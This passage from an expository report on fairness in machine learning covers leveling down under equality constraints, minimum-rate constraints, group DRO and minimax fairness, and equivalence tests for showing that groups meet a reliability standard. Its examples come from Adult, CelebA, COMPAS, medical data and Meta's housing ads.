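Hardt and colleagues consider it an advantage that the worst-predicted group limits performance for everyone. A developer who wants good results for X must first improve predictions for Y, so the burden of poor predictions shifts from the disadvantaged group to the developer. This is a real incentive if better data for Y is available at a price the developer will pay. But until the developer pays for it, patients in X bear much of the burden.

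### Who loses in experiments

Most developers work out these cut-offs with packages such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* ran sample code from both packages' guides. The Fairlearn test used Adult, a US census dataset for predicting whether someone has a high income. The only substantive changes to the sample code were to enforce three constraints in turn and to allow larger decision trees, so that the models could treat men and women differently.

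| Constraint | Who gained | Who lost |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Women | Men |
| Equal recall | Women | Men |
| Equal true negative rates | Men | Women |

The true negative rate is the share of low earners whom the model labels correctly. In the IBM test, which reweighted the training data, women again gained and men lost. (According to the paper's text, this test used German credit data, but the figure's caption lists Adult.) Methods that never set cut-offs explicitly can produce much the same results as those that do. The paper cites work by Michael Lohaus, who found that a range of methods for equalising selection rates made statistically indistinguishable decisions about individuals.

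In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested fairness methods on image classifiers using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They compared results for men with results for everyone else on 13 attributes. Every existing method they tried lowered accuracy for the worse-served group, and all but one also lowered recall for that group.

Their explanation is that large neural networks can fit their training images almost perfectly, with almost no errors in either group, leaving no gap to correct. The gap appears only on new images, because the model generalises better for one group than for the other. A method that enforces equality on the training images therefore can't target this gap. It can still disrupt training, for example by adding noise, and if that hurts the better-served group most, the gap shrinks while the model gets worse for everyone.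 In the extreme case, a model that guesses at random has equal recall for every group.

This diagnosis suggests enforcing the constraint on data the model hasn't trained on, and a later test supports doing so. In *OxonFair*, which introduces a newer fairness toolkit, Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) used Fairlearn to train a decision tree on the Adult dataset. The tree was perfect on the training data, with no gap in recall between groups, but on new data the gap was 8.8 points. Setting the cut-offs on held-out data reduced the gap to 1.1 points, with the same 81% accuracy. Better methods can therefore prevent failures that make everybody worse off for no reason. They don't prevent the trade-off in the cancer example, where the scores were accurate and the optimizer worked perfectly.

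Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured the losses from equalized odds on newer US census data. The study covered four prediction tasks, including income and employment, in 560 combinations of task, data split and random seed. Adjusting the cut-offs to equalize the odds lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both across the population and for the worst-served group when groups were defined by race and sex together. Plain accuracy may exaggerate the harm, because the method also changes how many people the model flags. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the true negative rate, fell by 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 for the worst-served group. After allowing for variation between reruns of the same model, Tomar found no sign that one group bore an unusual share of the loss.

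A limit on lost accuracy would have blocked nearly all the damaging models in this study. When the method narrowed a gap by race or sex, it kept accuracy within one point of the ordinary model's in only 1.7% of cases. In those cases, Tomar could not distinguish the harm to combined race-and-sex groups from random variation between reruns. Taken together, the study's other methods, which change the training data instead of the cut-offs, did no more harm than reruns. A two-point limit would still allow the equal-recall rule in the cancer example, where accuracy falls only from 80.0% to 78.3%.

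### Parity in housing ads

The same thing can happen when a regulator imposes parity on a working system. In 2022 Meta settled a US Department of Justice case about discrimination in housing ads. It agreed to bring the mix of people who see an ad, by race and sex, closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. The case concerns access to opportunities, not reliability, but the requirement has the same structure because it compares groups' shares and doesn't set how many people must see the ad.

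In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of otherwise identical ads, with Meta's new system switched on for one ad in each pair. The system met the settlement's requirements. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the audience's racial mix was more than 10% off the target without the system and less than 10% off with it. But the ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12% more. The researchers looked more closely at six pairs of ads for a hair product, which Meta's ordinary system showed mostly to Black women. In four of those pairs, both groups being compared saw the ad less often with the new system on.

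Six small pairs are weak evidence about any one kind of ad, and the two ads in each pair went to different audiences, so competition from other advertisers could explain some of the differences. The drop in reach across all 36 is more convincing. That drop also seems to have been avoidable, since splitting an ad's budget between groups reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost to advertisers.

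A simulation of an ad platform in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests a simple safeguard. When competition between advertisers had large side effects, the most profitable way to equalise exposure was to show important ads less often to the better-off group. Requiring the platform to show those ads as many times in total as before prevented this and ensured that at least one group benefited. Imana and colleagues recommend a similar condition for Meta.

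### What a gap hides

These losses can go unnoticed because fairness researchers commonly report overall accuracy and the difference between two groups on a measure such as recall, rather than each group's recall.

A report of this kind on the cancer program would show that equal recall cut the gap from 30 points to zero and accuracy from 80.0% to 78.3%, but would omit the 12 extra cancers missed in X. If the developer instead raised Y's recall to X's original level, the gap would also be zero, but accuracy would be 75.8%. A reader comparing the two reports would conclude that the first method was better, although the second finds 24 more cancers. Methods that level down therefore score better on the usual benchmarks.

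The gap can also widen when a model improves. Zietlow and colleagues added synthetic images to a training set of 10,000 photographs. Accuracy rose slightly overall, and from 85.7% to 85.9% for the worse-served group. But the gap in recall grew from 23.2 to 24.6 points, so the model would have done worse under a limit on that gap. In their main comparison, however, the method raised accuracy but lowered recall. They recommend judging a model by its error rate for the worst-served group and collecting more data from that group.

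### Constraining the minimum instead

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* proposes replacing equality constraints with minimum rate constraints, a form of floor. The developer looks for the most accurate model whose recall, precision or selection rate is at least $t$ for every group. As before, the method adjusts a separate cut-off for each group. It then discards any model that another beats on both accuracy and the lowest rate for any group. The developer can then see how much accuracy they would lose at each minimum.

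The paper works through two examples on the Adult data. The first looks at selection rates, the share of men and women whom the model labels as high earners. As the researchers tightened an ordinary equality constraint, the rate for men fell steadily. When they raised a minimum instead, the rate for women rose until it reached the rate for men, and then both rose together. When they set the minimum at exactly the rate women had under the equality constraint, women did as well as they had under that constraint, and men lost neither selections nor accuracy. The loss for men was therefore not necessary to help women on this data, a question the Fairlearn test had left open.

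The second example, which uses the true negative rate, shows the same pattern with more noise. Tightening the equality constraint tended to lower the rate for the better-served group. Raising the minimum increased the worse-served group's rate until the two groups were nearly equal, and the difference stayed close to zero as the minimum rose further.

Both examples come from the data the researchers used to choose the cut-offs, so they show that the better trade exists but not how well it would hold up for new people. They also confirm that achieving full equality without losses to any group substantially reduces accuracy. More than three quarters of the people in Adult are not high earners, so a model that labels many more people as high earners makes many more mistakes. The researchers accept that, for a given gap, raising the worse-served group usually reduces accuracy more than an equality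 constraint does. In medicine, a lower cut-off finds more cancers but doesn't make the program better at telling who has one. The researchers would have hospitals accept more false alarms among disadvantaged patients and pay for the extra follow-up.

Formal work on related rules fits these results. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) models an institution that accepts or rejects applicants and gives some weight to fairness. Increasing that weight never lowers any group's acceptance rate if fairness means a better result for the worst-off group, but it can lead the institution to accept fewer people from the advantaged group if fairness means a smaller gap between groups.

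The OxonFair toolkit lets developers impose minimums like these on models that classify text, images or tables. A developer chooses a quantity to maximise and a constraint with a set value, such as maximising accuracy while keeping recall at 70% or higher in every group. The toolkit then tests combinations of cut-offs on held-out data. If a patient's group isn't available when the model is in use, the toolkit can estimate it.

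Delaney and colleagues tested minimum recall on 26 attributes in CelebA. The table shows the accuracy that remained once every group reached the minimum.

| Minimum recall | Ordinary model | OxonFair |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89.0% | 89.9% |
| 75% | 84.5% | 87.3% |
| 90% | 77.6% | 81.8% |

The advantage grows as the minimum rises because the ordinary model had one cut-off for everybody, so reaching the minimum for one group meant flagging more people in the other group too. OxonFair could change the cut-off for only the group that fell short. The comparison is therefore better evidence for separate cut-offs than for OxonFair itself.

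Separate cut-offs also mean treating two people with the same score differently because of their race or sex. Delaney and colleagues call this a form of positive discrimination and warn that it may be inappropriate for legal or ethical reasons in many settings. The objection also applies to equality constraints that rely on separate cut-offs. A developer who can't use separate cut-offs has to improve the model or move a shared cut-off.

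A minimum alone doesn't rule out losses. Suppose a hospital uses a low cut-off that finds 95% of cancers in group X, then searches for the most accurate model with at least 60% recall in each group. The search may raise the cut-off for X and let recall fall towards 60%, which the constraint allows. OxonFair has an optional setting that prevents this by not letting any group's selection rate fall.

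When places are limited, maximising the lowest group's recall also leads to equal recall. Suppose a hospital has follow-up appointments for 40% of patients. As long as group X has higher recall than group Y, the developer can raise Y's recall by moving appointments from X to Y, so the two groups end up equal. X's loss helps Y, as in the hiring example with 75 interview places, so it isn't leveling down.

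### When parity is cheap, or corrects a mistake

Equality constraints don't always reduce accuracy much. On gender-related CelebA attributes, OxonFair cut the gap in recall from 26.4 points to 3.9, while accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 85.8%. In four of six tests on two datasets of social media posts and online comments, it improved the measure the researchers had chosen to maximise while also limiting the gap. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that part of that improvement came from better tuning, since nobody had tuned the original models for those measures.

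How much accuracy is lost depends heavily on what has to be equal. In a test on the COMPAS data with three racial groups, the original model had an overall accuracy of 66.1%. That rose to 66.6% when the small gap in accuracy between groups was halved, but fell to 61.2% when the gap in recall was narrowed from 15 points to 11. Because these figures are for overall accuracy, we can't tell from them whether a constraint that lowered it little or not at all was harmless to each group. The constraint in the cancer example also had little effect on overall accuracy.

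Parity is easier to defend where the records are wrong. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, give the example of bank clerks who are more lenient with men about repayment deadlines, which leaves women with more late payments on record for the same behaviour. Similarly, doctors may have underdiagnosed a disease in some groups.

Suppose groups X and Y each contain 100 patients with an 80% chance of having a disease and 100 with a 20% chance, but doctors have missed a random half of the cases in Y. A model trained on the records estimates that Y's high-risk patients have only a 40% chance. With a cut-off of 50%, it flags the high-risk patients in X and nobody in Y. If the developer has to equalise recall, the most accurate way, as measured against the records, is to flag Y's high-risk patients too.

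| Results for Y | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0% | 80% |
| Accuracy according to the records | 75% | 65% |
| True accuracy | 50% | 80% |

When tested against the same faulty records, the constraint appears to lower accuracy for Y by ten points. It actually raises Y's accuracy by thirty points and doesn't lower X's.

This works because the missing diagnoses are random, so recall among the recorded cases is a good guide to recall among all cases. If doctors had mostly missed mild disease, the records would overstate how well the program finds the disease in Y, and equalising recorded recall would leave a gap in actual recall. A minimum of 80% recall would have had the same effect as requiring equality. But a developer who doesn't know what level to require can use the recall in X, where the records are reliable, and an equality constraint does that automatically.

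Even critics of equality constraints want developers to measure gaps between groups. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* considers these gaps a helpful warning that a system may be harming groups in different ways. But it objects to using them to decide which model to deploy, citing Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Weerts and colleagues think fairness measures are particularly prone to this problem because they are simple stand-ins for more complicated ideas about equality and discrimination.

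The problem can arise without fairness software. A developer could train a hundred models in the ordinary way, discard those with too large a gap between groups, and release the most accurate one left. This would probably level down too, because the most accurate models with small gaps tend to be those with reduced accuracy for the better-served group.

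## What does it cost to improve the worst-served group?

Instead of narrowing a gap, a developer can train a model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. The standard method is group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss over all examples. Group DRO looks for the parameters $\theta$ that solve

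$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss for group $g$. This is the maximin objective described earlier.

### How group DRO works

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a version that works for large neural networks. Every group has a weight $q_g$, and the weights add up to one. Each round of training has three steps:

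1. Measure the model's current loss on examples from each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to one again.
3. Adjust the model slightly to reduce the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$.

Suppose groups X and Y start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 0.8. With a step size of 1, Y's weight rises to 65% after one round and, if the losses stay the same, to 77% after two. The weights stop shifting once the two losses are equal. The procedure takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

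Sagawa and colleagues tested it on two image datasets. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from land birds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a network can do well on average by looking at the background. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

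Each group here is defined by the right answer and another feature, such as having blond hair and being male. Accuracy for blond men is therefore the model's recall among men, and accuracy for men who aren't blond is its true negative rate among men. Raising the lowest of these figures protects people from both false negatives and false positives.

### Why it fails in overfitted networks

In computer vision, group DRO can fail for the same reason as equality constraints. If a large network fits its training images almost perfectly, every group's training loss is close to zero, so the algorithm has no badly served group to emphasise.

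The remedy is regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Sagawa and colleagues tried a penalty on large parameter values, at 1,000 to 10,000 times its usual strength, and also tried ending training early. The table gives accuracy on new images.

| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
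| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

Without extra regularization, group DRO helped the worst group on Waterbirds but not on CelebA. Regularization without group DRO made results for the worst group worse, because a regularized network can't fit every training image, and ordinary training leaves the remaining errors in the small groups, where they hardly affect the average.

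After a wider search for good settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds and from 94.9% to 92.9% on CelebA.

On CelebA, group DRO lowers overall accuracy by two points, but blond men are under 1% of the people pictured. In 1,000 photographs, eight or nine show blond men, and group DRO classifies about four more of these correctly. Total errors rise from 51 to 71, so there are about 24 more errors on photographs of everyone else. That is six extra errors for each one avoided, a worse rate than in the example with four candidate models, where moving from model 1 to model 2 adds four errors for each one avoided.

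### A cap on errors instead of the lowest maximum

A floor leads to a different training goal. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, compare maximin with a version that minimises the average error $\epsilon(h)$ of a model $h$ while capping the error of every group:

$$\min_h \ \epsilon(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \epsilon_g(h) \le \gamma \ \text{ for every group } g$$

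This requires accuracy of at least $1-\gamma$ for each group. The minimum rate constraints in the previous section impose the same kind of requirement by moving cut-offs after training.

Diana and colleagues describe training as a game between a learner, who chooses the model, and a regulator, who sets the weights. In the capped version, each group has an extra weight $\lambda_g$ on top of its share of the population. After every round the regulator changes it to

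$$\lambda_g \leftarrow \max\big(\lambda_g + \eta(\epsilon_g - \gamma),\ 0\big)$$

A group's extra weight grows while its error is above the cap and shrinks while its error is below it. If every group's error stays comfortably below the cap, all the extra weights fall to zero and training goes back to minimising average error. Under maximin, training never stops prioritising the worst-served group, because some group is always the worst.

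Both algorithms end by choosing at random among the models from all the rounds. For maximin with four groups, about 7,000 rounds guarantee a worst-group error within one point of the best possible, provided the learner finds the best model for the current weights in every round. The learner is guaranteed to do this with linear regression but not with neural networks.

Models 1 to 3 from the earlier example show that a tighter cap requires a larger sacrifice. Their error rates for Y are 16%, 13% and 12%.

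| Cap on each group's error | Best choice | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | Model 1 | 6.4% |
| 14.5% | Model 1 or 2, by coin toss | 7.3% |
| 13% | Model 2 | 8.2% |
| 12% | Model 3 | 10.4% |
| Below 12% | None | |

Each of the first three points of improvement for Y adds 0.6 points to the average error, while the last adds 2.2. Maximin requires that last point however much it raises the average error. A regulator who can see the whole curve can stop where it gets steep. Diana and colleagues found curves of this shape when they predicted crime rates in US communities and customers' responses to a Portuguese bank's marketing.

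For some measures, only the capped version is useful. A program that never flags anyone has a false positive rate of zero in every group, so it is perfect under maximin. On the COMPAS data, the most accurate model had a false positive rate of about 37% in its worst group. Capping that rate at 5% led to an overall error of 39%, and capping it at zero led to 44%.

Maximin often brings the worst-served groups close to equality without requiring it. As training focuses on the group with the highest error, that group's error falls and another's rises until the two meet. Groups that are easier to predict can still have lower error. When Diana and colleagues divided the COMPAS defendants by race and by sex, the maximin model's error was between about 29.5% and 32.5% for every group. Forcing the errors to be equal, with the same kind of classifier, raised every group's error to 38% to 39%. These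 figures come from the training data, so results for new defendants could differ.

### Avoiding needless harm to other groups

Plain maximin ranks two models the same if they are equally good for the worst-served group, even when one is worse for everybody else. In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) therefore first discard every model that is worse than another for some group and better for none, then choose the remaining model with the lowest loss for its worst-served group. Diana and colleagues address the same problem by choosing the model with the lowest average error among those that tie.

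No group can do better under strict equality than under maximin, which makes the worst-served group's loss as low as possible. If all groups have the same loss, that loss is also the worst group's, so it can't be lower than the worst group's loss under maximin. A regulator who insists on equality can start from the minimax Pareto model and make it worse for the better-served groups until all losses are equal. This at least shows how much performance those groups lose.

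With two groups, the Pareto-efficient model with the smallest gap is also the best one for the worst-served group. With three, it may not be. Suppose one model has errors of 5%, 12% and 15% for three groups, and another has errors of 9%, 10% and 16%. Neither is Pareto-worse, because the second is better for the middle group and the first is better for the other two. The second model has a smaller gap between its best-served and worst-served groups, 7 points instead of 10, but its worst-served group has an error of 16% instead of 15%.

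Martinez and colleagues tested their method by using intensive care notes to predict which patients would die. They defined eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.5% | 19.0% | 80.5 |
| Sampling every group equally | 79.4% | 66.8% | 22.6 |
| Minimax Pareto | 76.2% | 72.6% | 17.1 |
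| Minimax Pareto, then adjusted toward equality | 72.4% | 72.0% | 11.4 |

Sampling the groups equally raised the worst group's score by 48 points and lowered the average by 10. The minimax method raised the worst group's score by another 6 points and lowered the average by 3. The adjustment toward equality lowered the average by almost 4 more points and didn't help the worst group.

But average accuracy is a poor guide to the harm here. Most intensive care patients survive, so a model can have high average accuracy while failing to predict most deaths. A hospital that uses the predictions to find patients in danger might not regard the ten-point fall in accuracy as a loss.

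### Do simpler methods work as well?

Group DRO needs group labels for the training data and careful tuning. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares it with two simpler methods. One discards examples at random until every group is the size of the smallest. The other keeps all the data but draws from each group equally often during training. The comparison uses the two image datasets as well as CivilComments, where the task is to spot toxic comments, and MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

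| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.3% | 67.6% |
| Discarding data | 89.1% | 85.6% | 71.8% | 68.9% |
| Equal sampling | 87.6% | 84.3% | 72.0% | 69.6% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 69.9% | 78.0% |

Discarding data leaves only 5,548 of the 162,770 CelebA images, but it performs about as well as group DRO on three of the four datasets and trains seven times faster. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* offers a theoretical explanation.

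That paper (2022) proves that, for a simple linear classifier, balancing the groups lowers worst-group error when the data contains many extreme values. A large group supplies more of the extreme examples, which have an outsized influence on the classifier's boundary.

MultiNLI is the exception. Its misleading clue is a negation word such as "never", which appears in only a small part of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that discarding most of the data to remove such a mild clue does more harm than good, whereas group DRO can adjust the weights more finely.

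Ordinary training also did far better than it had in 2019, when its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 47.8%. The likely reason is tuning. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on held-out data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A developer with few group labels should therefore save them for choosing between models.

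Retraining only a network's last layer can be enough to improve results for the worst-served group. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network normally on the Waterbirds image dataset, and it classified 73.8% of the worst group correctly. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network got 93.7%. It had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer, which combines the features into an answer, gave too much weight to the background. Retraining that layer on a small balanced dataset matched or beat the best existing methods on the standard benchmarks. In a case like this, the network makes errors on the worst group because it misuses information it already has, so correcting them needn't reduce accuracy much for the other groups.

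A developer could also train a separate model for each group, so that no group's results depend on a compromise with another. But a small group's model would then have only that group's data to learn from. Martinez and colleagues cite work by Ustun and others that found disadvantages in this approach, and prefer a single model that can learn from everyone's data. Separate models also require knowing each person's group when the system is in use. Diana and colleagues point out that using such attributes for prediction can be illegal in areas like credit and insurance. Separate models are also harder to apply to people who belong to several overlapping groups.

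Results from medicine are less encouraging for all these methods. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested group DRO and several variations of ordinary training on health records. They concluded that improving on standard practice for a group of patients may require more data or a less noisy prediction problem. Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, compared eleven algorithms on ten medical imaging datasets and found that even the best bias-reduction methods were not significantly fairer than ordinary training. The rule for choosing the final model did make a significant difference, as it had for Idrissi and colleagues.

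The benchmarks probably make worst-group methods look more effective than they are. Waterbirds contains a deliberately added misleading clue, and a model improves by ignoring it. But a medical model may do badly on a group of patients because their scans are harder to read or their records are less complete, and changing the weights can't add the missing information.

### Newer results, from 2025 and 2026

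Group DRO assumes the training data represents each group accurately, which is risky when a group is small or its members change over time. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by altering each training example slightly before updating the weights. The algorithm chooses the changes that raise the model's loss most, with a penalty for large changes, so the model is trained to do well on plausible variations of each group.

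They tested this on the Adult income data, with six groups defined by race and income, and gave the test data a different mix of education levels from the training data.

| Method | Average across groups | Worst group | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 54.7% | 8.2% | 91.5 |
| Group DRO | 69.5% | 56.1% | 25.7 |
| Group DRO with uncertain groups | 71.5% | 61.3% | 19.3 |

The new method does much better than ordinary training. Its improvement over group DRO is less certain because it is about as large as the variation between the ten runs, although the lead was clearer when the researchers varied the education mix further. The averages count each group equally, so they don't measure the change in errors per person. White people on lower incomes make up 64% of the dataset but only a sixth of the average.

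Privacy protections make it harder to help small groups. Differential privacy limits how much a finished model can reveal about any one person's record. The usual training method does this by capping each example's influence on the model and adding random noise. A worst-group method is meant to increase the influence of examples from a badly served group, and the cap can cancel that increase.

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues avoid this by drawing examples from such groups more often and adjusting the cap to keep the privacy guarantee the same for everyone. They compared their method with ordinary private training at the same level of privacy.

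| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, new method | Average across groups, ordinary | Average across groups, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits with few 8s | 20.4% | 75.2% | 84.8% | 86.3% |
| CelebA (predicting sex) | 16.7% | 64.4% | 67.8% | 75.9% |
| Bank fraud | 0.9% | 46.3% | 50.0% | 57.8% |

The average rose along with the worst group on all three datasets, although it again counts each group equally. On the fraud task, accuracy for the worst group rose from 0.9% to 46.3%, but tossing a coin would get about 50% right in every group because the task has only two possible answers. A regulator who looked only at the size of the improvement could approve a model that no bank should use. Very small groups also remain a problem, because the privacy cap limits how much they can contribute and larger groups can outweigh them.

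### When the trade-off is real

Martinez and colleagues prove a result that helps to separate avoidable trade-offs from unavoidable ones. It applies to the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted chance and what happens, counted as 1 or 0. If the true chance is $p$ and the model predicts $h$, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (p-h)^2$$

A group's error has two parts. The first is irreducible error, which remains even when the model predicts the true chance of an outcome, because the outcome is uncertain. The second is the error added by predicting something other than the true chance. Only the second depends on the model, and when a single prediction has to serve all groups, reducing this error for one group can increase it for another.

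Suppose a shadow on a scan means an 80% chance of disease in group X and a 40% chance in group Y, and the model can't tell which group a patient belongs to. Four fifths of the patients with such a shadow are from group X.

| Prediction | Loss for X | Loss for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 72% for everyone (lowest average loss) | 0.166 | 0.342 |
| 50% for everyone (maximin) | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 80% for X, 40% for Y | 0.160 | 0.240 |

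As long as everyone gets the same prediction, making it more accurate for group Y makes it less accurate for group X. Maximin leads to a prediction of 50%, which is useless to a doctor. Both groups do better than under maximin if the model can distinguish them, or if a further test explains why the same shadow indicates different chances of disease. The conflict also disappears if the shadow indicates the same chance of disease in both groups, since one prediction is then right for everybody.

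Even with the best predictions, Y's loss is 0.24 and X's is 0.16. Y's outcomes are harder to predict from this scan, and no training method can change that. To close the gap, the developer has to make predictions worse for X or collect information that makes Y's disease easier to predict.

Limited capacity causes another kind of conflict. A simple linear model may be unable to apply different rules to X and Y even when its inputs identify each person's group, while a larger model could. Group DRO needs strong regularization to work, and this deliberately limits capacity, so part of the performance lost under group DRO comes from the regularization.

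Shortage of data is a different case, because collecting more data can help one group without taking anything from another. In one of the Waterbirds experiments, accuracy on new images was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest group, waterbirds on land, but only 1.0 point below for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant they tuned, so that training gave more weight to small groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. If the gap between training and new images shrinks with the square root of a group's size, about 170 more photographs of waterbirds on land would halve it for that group. Collecting them would probably be better than losing three points of average accuracy, though it may be harder to get more data on patients with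 a rare disease.

### A group whose errors won't fall

Maximin works badly when one group's errors can't be reduced. Suppose groups X and Y each have a loss of 0.3, and a third group, Z, has a loss of 0.6 that no model can lower. If group DRO starts with equal weights and uses a step size of 0.1, Z has 91% of the weight after 100 rounds and 99.5% after 200. X and Y then have almost no effect on training, and their losses could double before the algorithm shifted any weight back to them.

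Requiring Pareto efficiency rules out harm that helps nobody, but it still allows a large harm to X for a small gain to Z. A model that lowers Z's loss from 0.600 to 0.599 and raises X's from 0.3 to 0.5 is not Pareto-worse than the original, and maximin ranks it higher.

A cap on error fails in a similar way if it is lower than the lowest error achievable for Z. Z's extra weight then grows every round, so training behaves much like maximin, and the finished model still exceeds the cap. If Z can meet the cap, the extra weight stops growing. This is a practical reason to find out what error is achievable before setting a cap.

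Wrong labels can have the same effect as real uncertainty. If a hospital recorded Z's diagnoses carelessly, the model's loss for Z stays high however well it detects the disease, and training keeps adjusting the model to fit the mistakes. Martinez and colleagues assume that the labels are trustworthy, and Konti and colleagues warn that group DRO may give too much weight to small, noisy groups.

The weights can be unstable as well. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a related method for combining data from several sources, such as hospitals. It identifies two situations in which the usual ways of calculating uncertainty fail. If the sources are very similar, the data barely determines which one should count as the worst. If one source differs sharply from the others in a few respects,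 it can dominate the weighting. The paper proposes a way to calculate valid confidence intervals in both situations, but valid intervals don't make it a better idea to let one hospital determine the model for all the others.

One alternative is to minimise the largest regret, where a group's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss any model could achieve for it. Z's regret is zero, so Z no longer makes the model's predictions worse for X and Y. In the scan example, the resulting model predicts 60% for everyone, with losses of 0.20 for X and 0.28 for Y, each 0.04 above the lowest achievable.

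Regret is hard to measure because nobody knows the lowest achievable loss. A developer could estimate that loss for Z by training a model on Z alone, but if Z is small, the model will be poor and will make Z's errors look harder to avoid than they are. And if Z's errors are irreducible only because no better test exists yet, Z's regret is zero even though its patients still get wrong diagnoses. Regret is therefore more useful for training a model than for deciding whether to release it. A floor would still prevent the system from being used on Z's patients until a better test was developed.

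## How can a tester show that a standard has been met?

The four candidate models have exact reliability scores for each group. A real tester can only estimate these scores from a sample of cases, and must judge from the estimates whether the system meets the standard for everyone who will use it.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a tester tries a system on 100 people from each group, and it gets 96 right for X and 90 right for Y. The usual significance test assumes that the true rates are equal and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap this large, which here is a little under 10% of the time. The usual cut-off is 5%, so the tester reports no significant difference. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well, runs from one point in Y's favour to 13 points in X's.

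Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) say in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that reading a non-significant result as "no difference" is among the most widespread errors in science. A significance test misses large gaps when there are few cases and detects trivial ones when there are very many. If a system is right for 95.0% of 100,000 people in group X and 94.7% of 100,000 people in group Y, the gap is highly significant, though few regulators would care about it. A rule that passes every system with no significant gap also rewards developers for supplying little data.

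An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption. For a gap limit of $d$, the tester assumes that the true gap is too large,

$$|r_X - r_Y| \ge d$$

and passes the system only if the data make this implausible. The standard procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one against a gap of $d$ or more in X's favour and one against the same gap in Y's. Running both at the 5% level is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between $-d$ and $d$. In the small test, that interval runs from 0.1 to 11.9 points, so the system has not shown that it meets even a ten-point limit. In the large one it runs from 0.14 to 0.46, so the system meets a one-point limit despite its significant gap.

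Drug regulators have long treated a drug as equivalent to a reference drug when the 90% interval for the ratio between them falls within 0.80 to 1.25, as Tomek and colleagues explain. The fairmodels software uses the same range but checks only whether the measured ratio is inside it.

A floor requires only a single one-sided test for each group. The tester starts by assuming that $r_g$ is at or below the minimum $t$, and passes the group if the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval is above $t$. Group Y got 90 of 100 cases right, which puts the lower end at about 84%. With only 100 cases, a score five points above an 85% floor is therefore not enough to pass.

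This does not show that the system fails Y, though. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) proposes three verdicts for audits of gaps. The system passes if the interval lies inside the tolerance and fails if it lies wholly outside. Otherwise the verdict is insufficient information, which does not count as a pass. Huang and Hooker tried the method on quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers. Every insurer failed, with drivers in mostly non-white areas paying $34 to $158 a year more than drivers in white areas of comparable risk. The test concerned prices, but the same verdicts work for reliability.

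### How many cases?

The simplest floor test allows no errors. If a system's true reliability is $r$, it gets $N$ independent cases right in a row with probability $r^N$. To show reliability of at least $r$ with confidence $c$, the tester therefore needs

$$N = \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln r}$$

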